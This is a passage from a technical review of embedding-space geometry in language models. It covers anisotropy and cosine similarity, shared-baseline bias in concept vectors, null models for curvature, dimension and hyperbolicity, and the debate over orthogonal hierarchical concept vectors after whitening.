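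The mean cosine was a weaker predictor, with a linear correlation of 0.69. E5-large, an encoder trained for similarity, had a mean cosine of 0.70 between random sentences but only 0.2% of its variance in its top coordinate, and alternatives to cosine did not improve its results. Mistral-7B had a lower mean cosine, 0.47, but its top coordinate held more than ten times as large a share of the variance, and it was among the encoders where cosine did worse than the alternatives. A high mean cosine makes a single value hard to interpret, since 0.7 is average for random sentences in E5-large, but it does not necessarily make the ranking of pairs less accurate.

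Parupudi then deleted the ten strongest directions from each encoder. In the nine uneven encoders, cosine's correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the best alternative shrank by 87%. Deleting ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. This control matches the number of directions but not their variance, so it shows that the strongest directions matter but not what in them lowers the correlation. In the ten more even encoders, deleting the strongest directions lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014, so some of the deleted variance was signal.

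Most of the uneven encoders were plain language models, the kind that interpretability research usually studies. But a model's training did not reliably predict whether it was uneven. E5-Mistral was uneven despite being trained for cosine similarity, while multilingual BERT, a plain language model, was not. Measuring the variance of each coordinate is easy and safer than guessing from the training.

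### Differences that share a baseline

Building concept vectors by subtraction also inflates cosines, and none of these corrections reliably removes that inflation. Suppose a researcher averages activations on sentences about anger (a), on sentences about the sea (b) and on neutral sentences (c), and takes a − c and b − c as the "anger" and "sea" directions. Both directions contain −c, so they share any random error in c.

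Assume the worst case, in which the three sets of sentences do not differ at all. Then a, b and c are independent vectors with the same mean μ and the same total variance v. The dot product of the two directions is

(a − c)·(b − c) = a·b − a·c − b·c + c·c.

The first three products each have expected value ‖μ‖², while c·c has expected value ‖μ‖² + v. When the products are combined with their signs, the ‖μ‖² terms cancel and leave v. The expected squared length of each difference is 2v, so the cosine is close to v/2v = 0.5. With 4,096 equally varying coordinates, its standard deviation is 0.012, so two meaningless concept vectors would almost always have a cosine between 0.46 and 0.54. Centring the activations first does not change the cosine, because the subtraction already cancels the mean.

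A larger comparison set reduces this effect. If a and b are averages over m sentences and c is an average over n, the expected cosine is m/(m + n). With 100 sentences per concept and 1,000 neutral ones, it falls to 0.09. One can also split the neutral sentences in half and use a different half for each concept, which makes the errors independent.

Neither method helps if the neutral sentences differ systematically from all the concept sentences, for instance by being shorter or by lacking an instruction. Every concept vector then includes that difference, and collecting more data only makes the estimate of it more precise. The single component that dominated the six metacognition directions in the study discussed earlier may be an example. A useful baseline is the cosine between unrelated concepts whose vectors were computed with the same neutral sentences. If "anger" and "sea" have a cosine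 of 0.6, then a cosine of 0.65 between "anger" and "fear" is weak evidence of a similarity specific to emotions.

### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy is inherent to the use of context, or at least a by-product of it. Other researchers attributed it to rare tokens. During training, a model lowers the scores of all tokens that do not come next, which repeatedly pushes the embeddings of rare tokens in a common direction.

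Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested the rare-token explanation on models to which it should not apply. Character-level and byte-level models have no rare words in their vocabulary, yet they were at least as anisotropic as ordinary language models. In speech models, every layer had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.2. Most of the convolutional image models were close to isotropic.

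Godey and colleagues then looked at attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions. Attention compares a "query" vector at one position with "key" vectors at others and gives most weight to the largest dot products. In a version of BERT, the average query and average key drifted into parallel or opposite directions during training, while attention became more concentrated on a few positions. The researchers propose that training favours concentrated attention, which produces the drift. They could follow the drift through training only in a text model. An untrained transformer block also made its inputs slightly more similar to one another, which supports a role for the architecture.

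Their title is too strong, since one of the vision transformers they tested, MiT, was isotropic. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the larger language models in the Pythia family are also exceptions. Training adjusts the final normalisation layer of these models in a way that makes the vectors more isotropic. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that larger training batches consistently raised the effective rank, a measure of how many directions a model uses, while weaker weight decay lowered it. Transformers thus seem to have a tendency towards anisotropy that training can strengthen or overcome.

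Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) returned to word frequency as an explanation. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, they argue that early training mostly reinforces the directions along which activations already vary, especially for frequent tokens. In ten models, they found the main directions of variation in early activations and measured how strongly the training gradients pointed along them. As a control, they did the same for an equal number of perpendicular directions. The gradients were often more than ten times as strong along the main directions, though the effect was weaker late in training.

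This control is too easy to beat. The gradient for a layer's weights is a sum of products of input activations and error signals, so it will naturally be larger along directions in which the activations vary more. The perpendicular directions are, by construction, those in which the activations vary less. The paper's p-values for this test are also often 0.048, the lowest possible with 20 random controls.

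### When the coordinates are arbitrary

All these measurements take a model's coordinates as given, but training does not always determine them. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies simple recommender systems, which predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. For example, if a user has the vector (3, 2) and two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), the predictions are 5 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. If we divide the second coordinate of each item by 10 and multiply the user's by 10, the predictions are still 5 and 1, but the cosine between the items, now (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), is 0.98. Rescaling the first coordinate instead would make it −0.98.

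This freedom depends on the model's regularisation, a penalty on large values during training. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, every rescaling is equally good. Steck and colleagues show that when the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the cosines are unique but may not reflect meaning. The proofs cover only linear models, but the researchers expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties.

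Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem is using cosine on vectors trained for dot products. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, rescaling a coordinate generally changes those lengths, so the scales are no longer arbitrary. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary scales have already changed the angles.

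Bouhsine's proof has a gap. The items (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 have length 1 and cosine 0. Multiplying their first coordinates by 1.4 and their second by 0.2 keeps both lengths at 1 but raises the cosine to 0.96. With many varied items no such rescaling exists, so the conclusion should hold for realistic data. The conclusion covers models trained on normalised vectors, as many text encoders are. Bouhsine concedes that the original warning still applies to deep networks without that constraint, including ordinary language models.

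*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the argument from rescaling to any invertible linear transformation and recommends measures that such transformations leave unchanged. Some of these transformations can be applied inside a transformer without changing its output. In BERT, one can stretch a coordinate of all the queries in an attention head and shrink the same coordinate of the keys by the same factor, because only their dot products affect the output. This would change the size of the cosine that Godey and colleagues tracked between the average query and the average key, but not its sign, so their finding that the two drift in parallel or opposite directions does not depend on the scaling. Normalisation layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor. Doubling that factor and halving the weights applied to the coordinate in the next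 step leaves the model's output the same, but changes the cosines measured between the two steps.

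## Null models for the shape of an embedding space

Some claims are about the shape of a whole set of embeddings, for example that word vectors lie near a low-dimensional surface, that their space is curved, that their distances follow a tree-like hierarchy, or that they form clusters. High dimension and uneven spread also affect the statistics used to support all these claims. In *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, Daniel Quigley compares several of these statistics on real embeddings and on random points that resemble them.

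### Four null models

Let X be a table with one row per word and one column for each of d coordinates. The isotropic null is a table of the same size filled with independent standard normal numbers. The covariance-matched null is a table of the same size in which each row is μ + Lε, where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the rows of X, L is a matrix with LLᵀ = Σ, and ε is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, drawn separately for each row.

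The coordinate-permuted null shuffles the entries of each column independently. Shuffling whole rows, as researchers do when they compare two models, would only reorder the same points. For the shuffled-text null, researchers shuffle the words of the training corpus and train new embeddings on the result.

| Null model | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Number of points and coordinates | Everything else |
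| Covariance-matched | Mean, variances and correlations | Clusters, curved shapes, non-Gaussian coordinates |
| Coordinate-permuted | The exact values in each coordinate | All relations between coordinates |
| Shuffled-text | Word frequencies, training algorithm and settings | Which words occur together |

A statistic can be significant under one null model but not another. Suppose half the points in a plane lie near (1, 1) and the other half near (−1, −1). The covariance-matched null is a cloud stretched along the same diagonal and densest in the middle. The coordinate-permuted null has four clusters, near (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

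The correlation between the two coordinates appears in the covariance-matched null but not in the permuted one, so it reflects the covariance. The empty middle appears only in the permuted null, so the values of the individual coordinates are enough to explain it. Neither null has exactly two clusters, so something else must explain that pattern.

Beating all three nulls does not show where a pattern comes from. Word frequency, the training algorithm and the contexts in which words occur all shape embeddings, and only the shuffled-text null removes the contexts while keeping the other two.

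### The standardised excess

To compare a statistic T with a null model, Quigley computes the standardised excess:

(T(X) − mean of T on null data) / standard deviation of T on null data.

Most comparisons use ten null datasets, and a result about 3 standard deviations or more from the null mean, in either direction, counts as a departure from the null. The method uses this distance because a rank-based p-value could not fall below 1/11 with so few datasets. But a standard deviation estimated from ten values is typically off by about a quarter, which is another reason to look at the raw difference as well.

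The denominator also leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of words. In a second sample of words from the same embeddings, one curvature score changed by three null standard deviations. Quigley therefore estimates that an excess must reach about 7 to be convincing, though a single repeat sample is weak evidence for that figure.

### Local dimension

The number of points within distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r on a line, r² on a surface and rᵐ in m dimensions. In high dimensions, most of a point's nearest neighbours are therefore at almost the same distance from it. The Levina–Bickel estimator uses this to estimate the dimension around each point:

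m = 1 / [average of log(r_k / r_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1],

where r_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour. With k = 20, an estimate of 26 means that the 20th neighbour is typically about 4% farther away than the nearer ones. An estimate of 61 means about 1.6%.

Quigley sampled 2,000 words each from 300-dimensional GloVe and Word2Vec embeddings, evenly across bands of word frequency, and scaled every vector to length 1. The average local dimension was 25.9 for GloVe and 27.2 for Word2Vec. Null models matched to each embedding's covariance gave 60.6 and 71.3, giving standardised excesses of −118 and −125.

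The null points spread over all 300 dimensions, but the estimator gives only 61 to 71 because 2,000 points are far too few to fill such a space. The estimate of 26 for GloVe therefore can't be taken as its true dimension. Because it is lower than the null estimates, it does show that the words around a given word vary in fewer directions than the covariance alone would predict.

To test what causes the low local dimension, Quigley trained new embeddings on 500 million tokens of Wikipedia, using GloVe and skip-gram, an algorithm that learns to predict the words near a given word. Quigley also ran each algorithm on three copies of the text with the tokens shuffled within blocks of 100 million. Skip-gram's local dimension was 33.8 below its null on intact text but only 4.6 below on shuffled text, or 13% of the original deficit. GloVe's went from 21.6 below its null to 4.0 above. Low local dimension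 thus depends mostly on which words occur together.

Dimension over longer distances behaved differently. The correlation dimension measures how fast the number of pairs of points within distance r grows with r. Skip-gram's correlation dimension was 7.3 below its null on intact text and 9.4 below on shuffled text. GloVe showed the same pattern, so word frequency and the training method are enough to produce low dimension at these distances.

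### Curvature

Ollivier–Ricci curvature measures how much the neighbourhoods of nearby points overlap. Link each word to its 15 nearest neighbours. For two linked words x and y, imagine a pile of sand with half on x and half spread evenly over x's neighbours. Let W be the smallest average distance the sand must travel to form the same arrangement around y. The curvature of the link is

κ = 1 − W / d(x, y),

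where d(x, y) is the distance between the words. Sand on shared neighbours need not move, so more overlap means higher curvature. Two words with the same neighbours would score about 0.5.

Neighbourhoods overlap in random data too, so positive curvature alone is not evidence of structure. The mean curvature was 0.167 for GloVe and 0.134 for Word2Vec, compared with 0.075 and 0.052 for their covariance-matched nulls. The standardised excess over the null was 45 for GloVe and 146 for Word2Vec.

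Skip-gram exceeded its null by 0.101 on the Wikipedia text and by 0.092, or 91% as much, after retraining on shuffled text. The two sets of embeddings reach these similar scores in different ways, so the small difference doesn't show that the contexts of words hardly matter. In the shuffled versions, the best-connected word had about 900 links, and neighbourhoods overlapped because they shared a few such hubs. On intact text, no word had more than 74 links, and the overlap was spread across the vocabulary. The cause of the curvature on intact text therefore remains unknown.

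GloVe's curvature was above its null on intact text (0.105 against 0.063) and below it on shuffled text (0.118 against 0.156). This is weak evidence that the excess curvature on intact text comes from word contexts, because shuffling also reduced the effective dimension of the GloVe vectors from 96 to 11, which makes the two nulls hardly comparable.

Claims of negative curvature also need a null model. Hyperbolic space has constant negative curvature, and its volume grows so fast with distance that it can hold a branching tree with little distortion. *HELM* (2025), which builds language models in hyperbolic space, takes the negative Ricci curvature of token embeddings as a sign of local hyperbolicity. But on a different version of Ricci curvature, Forman's, GloVe averaged −51.7, while its covariance-matched null, made of random points without any hierarchy, averaged an even more negative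 −58.8.

### Tree-likeness

Gromov hyperbolicity measures how closely distances resemble those in a tree. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two distances within the pairs. In a tree, the two largest of these three sums are always equal. δ is half the difference between them, usually taken as the maximum over many sets of four points. *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings* (Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova et al., 2019) divides 2δ by the largest distance in the data, which gives a ratio between 0, the value for a tree, and 1.

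They found ratios of 0.17 to 0.26 for image networks' features and 0.97 for points on an ordinary sphere. They concluded that image data suit hyperbolic space, since the image ratios were much closer to 0 than to 1.

Random points in high dimensions also have low ratios. Four equidistant points have δ = 0, because they could be the tips of a star with four equal arms, which is a tree. In 300 dimensions, distances between random unit vectors average about 1.41 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so almost any four are nearly equidistant. *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average* (2024) likewise reports that δ tends to zero for points from a Gaussian distribution as the dimension grows, although Euclidean space is not hyperbolic.

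The scale is misleading too, because the ratio can't exceed 0.59 with the straight-line distances that Khrulkov and colleagues used between image features. A square reaches this limit. With sides of length 1, its three sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, so 2δ is 0.83, and dividing by the diagonal of 1.41 gives 0.59. Ptolemy's inequality, which relates the six distances among four points, implies that no other arrangement gives a higher ratio. The ratio for a sphere can be close to 1 only if one measures distances along its surface.

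On the same scale, Quigley found ratios of 0.19 for GloVe and 0.17 for Word2Vec, compared with 0.21 and 0.20 for their covariance-matched nulls. The standardised excesses were −1.3 and −2.0, so neither embedding was clearly more tree-like than random points. Before its vectors were scaled to length 1, GloVe had a ratio of 0.09 against 0.19 for its null, an excess of −5.3. But among the Wikipedia embeddings, the drop in the ratio for unscaled vectors was at least as large after training on shuffled text as after training on intact text. Word frequency and vector length can therefore produce a low ratio without any hierarchy of meaning.

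Similar claims about large language models lack this comparison. *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Yang, B B et al., 2024) reports ratios of 0.06 to 0.12 among the input embeddings of the tokens in a prompt as evidence of strong tree-like structure. Its reference values were 0.99 for a sphere and 0.62 for random graphs.

A rough calculation suggests a much lower baseline. The ratio for random points falls roughly with the square root of the effective dimension. Word2Vec, with an effective dimension of 178, has a null ratio of 0.20, so vectors with an effective dimension of about 1,700, as in LLaMA 3.1, should score about 0.06 by chance. The measured ratios for LLaMA3-8B, a close relative, were 0.06 to 0.08. This estimate ignores differences in vector length and in the number of tokens, but it suggests that a strong tree-like structure is unlikely.

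The paper also reports that vectors for words such as "to" and "and" are shorter than those for "animal" and "fruit", which are shorter than those for "dog" and "apple". It interprets this as a hierarchy from general to specific. But the three groups also differ in frequency, averaging about 4,900, 290 and 100 occurrences in the data, so testing this interpretation requires comparing general and specific words of equal frequency.

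*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports 818,904 measurements from ten models and concludes that final layers are more tree-like than middle layers. The paper defines its ratio as δ, not 2δ, divided by the largest distance, and uses straight-line distances, so no value should exceed 0.29. Yet it reports medians of about 0.995 in the middle layers of one model and 0.405 to 0.694 in the final layers of six models. The calculation must differ from the stated formula, and until someone resolves the discrepancy, the results are not evidence about tree-likeness. The study includes a control with random weights for one architecture but no covariance-matched null.

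### When the null model does not fit

A covariance-matched null needs enough data to estimate the covariance. Suppose 50 vectors are spread evenly over 300 dimensions. Once their mean is subtracted, they span at most 49 dimensions, so the fitted covariance has no variance in the other 251. Points drawn from it fill only 49 dimensions, so their estimated dimension is too low, and the comparison may miss a real deficit in the data's dimension. Quigley says the bias runs in the opposite direction, which contradicts the paper's own explanation that the null is more concentrated than the data. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, a good estimate of the covariance requires many thousands of vectors.

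With fewer vectors, one can use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which replaces Σ by

(1 − α)Σ + α · (tr(Σ)/d) · I.

Shrinkage blends Σ with a covariance that has the same total variance spread equally across all directions, in a proportion α that depends on the data. The result has variance in every direction, but that variance is spread more evenly than in the data. This mismatch caused the spurious excess curvature mentioned earlier and a spurious dimension deficit of 2.9 to 4.6 standard deviations. Both errors look just like the findings for real embeddings, so a modest excess over a shrunken null is weak evidence.

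Scaling vectors to length 1 creates another mismatch, because it changes the covariance of the null data after the fit. Quigley therefore compares the effective dimension, or participation ratio, of the real and null data, and treats a difference of more than three standard deviations as a failure. The GloVe null passed at 1.8 standard deviations, but the Word2Vec null failed at 13. The Word2Vec null vectors were less evenly spread than the real ones, which lowers their local dimension and raises their curvature, so the reported differences are too small. Passing the check does not guarantee a good fit, since very different sets of variances can have the same effective dimension.

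Estimates of dimension and curvature also depend on the number of points. For random points with variances similar to GloVe's, the estimated dimension falls from 63.8 with 2,000 points to 31.7 with 50, while curvature rises from 0.067 to 0.231. A small cluster of words will therefore seem lower-dimensional and more curved than the whole vocabulary even if its members were chosen at random, so it should be compared with a random subset of the same size. In GloVe, k-means clusters were about as curved as such subsets, but their dimension was 8 to 25% lower.

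### Clusters and token networks

Dense clusters might explain both low local dimension and high curvature, so Quigley removed them and measured again. GloVe kept 73% of its excess curvature without its three densest clusters, and Word2Vec kept 91% without its seven. Local dimension hardly changed. The clusters contained news boilerplate, first names, athletes and decimal numbers, but not colours, animals or emotions. The same method found no clusters in the shuffled-text embeddings Quigley tested, so the clusters depend on which words occur together. But many seem to reflect document format more than categories of meaning.

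*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) applied two of these null models to six language models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. Each token in the vocabulary is a node in a network, and two tokens are linked if the cosine between their input embeddings exceeds a threshold. Hu set the threshold so that tokens averaged 1.4 to 2.6 links, and gave each null network the same number of links as the real one.

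Most tokens had few links, while a small number had very many. The covariance-matched null had a similar distribution of links without any growth process. The distribution is therefore not evidence for growth in which well-connected nodes gain more links, a process often used to explain networks with this pattern.

However, the real networks were much more fragmented than their nulls. The largest connected group contained 2 to 13% of tokens, compared with 17 to 55% in the covariance-matched null and 36 to 83% in the coordinate-permuted null. Spelling variants account for part of this, since 26 to 42% of links joined tokens that differ only in capitalisation or surrounding spaces. When Hu merged these variants, the largest group still held only 3 to 12% of the merged tokens, against 22 to 63% in the covariance-matched null. Trained embeddings therefore have many small clusters that neither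 covariance nor spelling variants explain. Without a shuffled-text null, it is unclear how much of this clustering comes from meaning and how much from frequency or training.

Hu also tested whether a model moves along these links as it writes. In Qwen3-8B, 9.1% of consecutive pairs of different tokens were linked, more than 5,000 times the rate for random pairs from the vocabulary. But shuffling the generated tokens only lowered the rate to 8.4%. In the other five models, linked tokens followed each other less often in the real order than in the shuffled one. The tokens in a text tend to come from the same part of the network, but models do not generally choose the next token by following a link from the previous one.

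## Do orthogonal concept vectors show a hierarchy?

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) propose that language models encode hierarchies, such as dog, mammal and animal, as right angles between vectors. They also propose that sibling categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, form a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to more dimensions. Critics obtained much the same geometry from meaningless categories, and Park, Choe and colleagues then added several controls to the version they presented at ICLR 2025.

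### What the theory predicts

Adding a vector ℓ to a model's final activation changes the log-odds between two tokens by the dot product of ℓ with the difference between their unembedding vectors. An ideal "animal" vector would make animal words more likely without changing the odds between any two of them, such as "dog" and "parrot". The unembedding vectors of all animal words must then have the same dot product with it. Those of all other words must also share a value, which can be set to 0 by choosing the origin.

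The difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors separates mammals from other animals, and moving along the "animal" vector must not affect that choice. For a parent concept w and a child concept z, this gives

ℓ_w · (ℓ_z − ℓ_w) = 0.

The "mammal" vector is the "animal" vector plus a perpendicular part specific to mammals, so the parent and child vectors are not perpendicular to each other. If the model can give any probabilities to k mutually exclusive categories, as the theory assumes, their vectors form a simplex with k corners, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

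### Whitening and the causal inner product

As with the recommender systems above, a model's predictions don't determine the angles between its unembedding vectors, because one can apply any invertible matrix to those vectors and undo it in the final activations. Park and colleagues therefore look for a "causal inner product", a version of the dot product under which concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as a person's sex and the language of the text, are perpendicular. They estimate it by whitening the unembedding:

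g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]),

where γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, and the mean and covariance are over the whole vocabulary.

After whitening, the vectors have variance 1 in every direction. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) shows that the k strongest of d directions therefore always end up with k/d of the total variance. In the image encoder CLIP, the 95 strongest of 768 directions went from about two thirds of the variance to 12%. Whitening also raises the effective dimension to d. Gemma-2B, the main model in the dispute, has 2,048 dimensions, so cosines between random whitened tokens have a standard deviation of only about 0.022, and a study that looks for right angles after whitening will find many.

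### The test on WordNet

WordNet is a database that arranges English words by what is a kind of what. Park and colleagues took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from it, each with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. For each concept w, they computed the mean E(g_w) and covariance Cov(g_w) of its words' whitened vectors, and from these the concept vector:

u = Cov(g_w)† E(g_w), rescaled to length 1, and ℓ_w = (u · E(g_w)) u.

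Here † marks a pseudo-inverse, which works even when the covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse. The estimator is a variant of linear discriminant analysis that favours directions along which the concept's words have a high average and little spread. Most concepts have far fewer words than there are dimensions, so the covariance estimate uses the Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage described earlier. The examples below use the plain average of the words' vectors instead, which gives a similar result and is easier to calculate with.

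The cosine between ℓ_parent and ℓ_child − ℓ_parent was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy. The verb hierarchy and a second model, LLaMA-3-8B, gave similar results. With centring but no whitening, the cosines were not close to 0.

### Bleggs and rubes

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They applied the method to emotion words grouped under categories such as joy, sadness and anger, expecting opposites such as joy and sadness to point in opposite directions. They also tried nonsense categories, each a list of about 100 unrelated things such as toasters, penguins and submarines. Finally, they kept the animal categories but replaced Gemma's unembedding with an untrained, random one. In all three tests, the plots looked much like the originals.

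Their simplest argument uses a made-up vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. Whitening makes the six vectors perpendicular and equally long, say of length 1, whatever they were before. Now declare that a, b and c are "bleggs", that d, e and f are "rubes", and that a is the only "lant", a kind of blegg. The blegg vector is the average (a + b + c)/3. Its dot product with a is 1/3, and its dot product with itself is 3/9, which is also 1/3. So

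ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0,

and the theorem holds exactly for categories that mean nothing.

Golechha and colleagues add the three vectors instead of averaging them, which would give 1 − 3 = −2. Their conclusion still holds, because the disputed estimator averages the vectors, which gives exactly 0. They also ignore that whitening subtracts the mean, which gives each pair of vectors a cosine of −0.2, as with the six centred concept vectors earlier. The result is still exactly 0, because the blegg average has the same dot product with each blegg as with itself.

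When there are no more tokens than dimensions, whitening erases everything the model has learned about which tokens are alike, because any set of linearly independent vectors ends up in the same arrangement. This doesn't happen in Gemma-2B, which has 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions. There, whitening fixes only the average squared cosine, at about 1/2,048, and particular groups of words can remain similar. A hundred animal words with pairwise cosines of 0.3 would barely change the average, because they account for only 4,950 of about 33 billion pairs. The theorem is therefore not guaranteed to hold for every invented hierarchy, but it still holds approximately if the words are nearly perpendicular, as random words are.

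### Simplices and convex hulls

Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line. More generally, k random points in d dimensions form a simplex with probability 1 if k is at most d + 1. The vectors for five nonsense categories in 2,048 dimensions therefore form a simplex just as reliably as those for five kinds of animal.

Park and colleagues represent a category, such as mammal, bird and fish, by the convex hull of its members' vectors, which is the region they enclose. Finding unrelated vectors outside the hull would not be evidence for this picture. The hull of k points has at most k − 1 dimensions, so with only a few points it has no volume in the full space, and a random point lies outside it with probability 1.

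Adding more points barely raises the chance that a random vector x lies in their convex hull. If x lies in the hull of y₁, …, y_m, then x is a weighted average of them, so x·x is a weighted average of the dot products x·yᵢ, and at least one of these must be at least as large as x·x. For random whitened vectors in 2,048 dimensions, x·x is about 2,048, while x·yᵢ has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 45. At least one dot product would therefore have to be about 45 standard deviations above the mean, but the largest among 256,000 random vectors would typically be about 4.5 above it. The number of points needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

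Park, the first author, replied publicly to the critics. On simplices, Park said that the paper's contribution is to give concept vectors a length, which leads naturally to polytopes (shapes with flat sides, such as simplices). The theory also predicts that the words of each category cluster at its corner, but in practice they were slightly dispersed.

Clustering would be better evidence than the simplex itself, but the original plots show the same words that were used to compute the concept vectors. If we average the whitened vectors of 100 random words and project each word onto this average, scaled so that the average itself is at 1, the 100 words land at 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.22, because each is part of the average. All other words land around 0 with the same spread. A random list of words therefore looks like a well-defined category in such a plot, so testing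 whether a list is a real category requires words that were left out of the average.

### The added baselines

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines but disputed the emotion result, because the critics' plot of joy and sadness did not include an estimated joy vector. With both vectors estimated from the critics' own word lists, sadness had a cosine of 0.22 with joy and 0.68 with sadness − joy. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give 0 and 0.71. For random directions, 0.22 is ten standard deviations above zero, so joy and sadness are clearly related. The theory predicts this for siblings because they share the vector of their parent, here "emotion". It does not predict a negative cosine for opposites.

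One of the new baselines replaces each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosines were then far from 0, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that high dimension alone does not explain the right angles. They are correct, but this baseline is a very weak test. If a random parent p and a child c are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between p and c − p is −0.71, because c − p contains −p.

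Another baseline shuffles the unembedding vectors among the tokens. This keeps the same set of vectors and the nesting of the word lists, so every word in the "mammal" list is still in the "animal" list, but the vectors no longer match the words' meanings. A separate check repeats the test with a random 70% of each concept's words, drawn separately for parent and child.

| Measurement | Real unembedding | Shuffled unembedding |
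|---|---|---|
| Cosine of parent with child − parent, all words | near 0 | near 0 |
| The same, with separate 70% samples | near 0 | about −0.2 |
| Average projection of held-out words on their concept (1 = full member) | near 1 | near 0 |
| Cosine between sibling concepts | clearly positive | near 0 |

The first row shows that the original test fails against the shuffled null. Park and colleagues attribute this to set inclusion. Suppose the parent has N words with perpendicular vectors of length L, and the child has n of those words. Only shared words contribute to the dot product of the two averages, which is n·L²/(nN) = L²/N. The dot product of the parent average with itself is N·L²/N², which is also L²/N. The difference between the child and parent averages is therefore perpendicular to the parent average, for the same reason as with the bleggs.

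### What the split test measures

Separate samples break this equality, and the same calculation predicts by how much. Only 70% of the child's sampled words are also in the parent's sample, so the dot product between the averages is still L²/N, but the parent average, now over fewer words, has a squared length of L²/(0.7N). The expected cosine works out as

−0.3 / √(N/n − 0.4).

This is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.19 if it has three times as many, close to the value of −0.2 in the shuffled data. Sampling alone produces that −0.2, although Park and colleagues call it "highly nontrivial" in a high-dimensional space and it is about nine standard deviations from zero, using the standard deviation for random directions.

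The real vectors avoid this bias because animal words share a component. Averaging preserves that component and mostly cancels the parts specific to each word, so the result depends little on which words are sampled. The split test therefore shows that WordNet categories are coherent in the unembedding. The held-out words in the third row show this more directly, and there is no reason to expect the critics' nonsense categories to pass that test.

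It is doubtful that the right angles are further evidence of hierarchy. If the children of a concept divide up all its words without overlap, the parent average is the weighted average of the child averages. The differences ℓ_child − ℓ_parent, weighted by the number of words, then add up to zero, and so do their dot products with the parent. Some children can be more "animal" than average only if others are less so. WordNet's categories do not divide up this neatly, but a typical cosine near 0 is still largely a result of the calculation. The informative quantity is how far the cosines for individual concepts are from 0. The paper plots these cosines but does not summarize their spread.

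A more demanding null model would keep the real animal words but draw each "child" at random from among them. On average, a random subset of animals lies as far along the parent vector as the full set does, so the difference between the two should also be nearly perpendicular to the parent. Neither side reports this test. Without it, we can't tell whether the right angles depend on the child being a real category, such as mammals, or would appear for any selection of animals. The positive cosines between siblings, which disappear when the vectors are shuffled, are better evidence that the unembedding reflects the hierarchy.

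Park and colleagues also report an intervention. Adding the plant-to-animal direction to the final activation raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. These changes are dot products of the same vectors, computed without another run of the model, and they are again measured on the words used to build the directions. Two random sets of 100 words each would give a change of about 6.4 between the sets and about 0 between subsets of one set. By this estimate, 5.1 exceeds chance only if the plant and animal sets have more than about 150 words each. The largest reported effect, 14.4 for the scientist-to-contestant direction, probably exceeds chance, since two random sets of the minimum size of 50 would give about 9.

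### Whitening and word co-occurrence

The right angles appear only after whitening, so their significance depends on whether whitening reveals a model's structure or distorts it. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, 2025) compared the positions of 301 words along 28 scales, such as kind to cruel, with human ratings of the same words. Whitening lowered the average correlation between the positions and the ratings by about 20%. They suggest that scales such as soft–hard and kind–cruel overlap because people associate softness with kindness, and that whitening removes this overlap. But *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) found no meaningful features in an unembedding without whitening. Whether whitening helps seems to depend on the task, which makes it hard to treat the whitened angles as the true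 ones.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose word co-occurrence as a simpler source for the geometry. They found that how often two words appear near each other in text falls roughly exponentially with their distance in WordNet. They then constructed vectors whose dot products follow this curve, without training a language model. With separate 70% samples, the differences between child and parent were again close to perpendicular to the parent, while shuffled parents gave clearly different values.

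This model still contains the hierarchy, because distances in WordNet determine its dot products. But it removes any mechanism by which a language model could adjust "animal" and "mammal" separately, and that mechanism was the original reason to expect right angles. Nava and Wyart also tested a prediction that depends more directly on the hierarchy. The main directions of variation should separate broad groups, such as plants and animals, before finer ones, such as birds and fish. In many small hierarchies sampled from WordNet, Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors matched this pattern much better than the same vectors shuffled among the words.

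## Searching a large vocabulary for the best match

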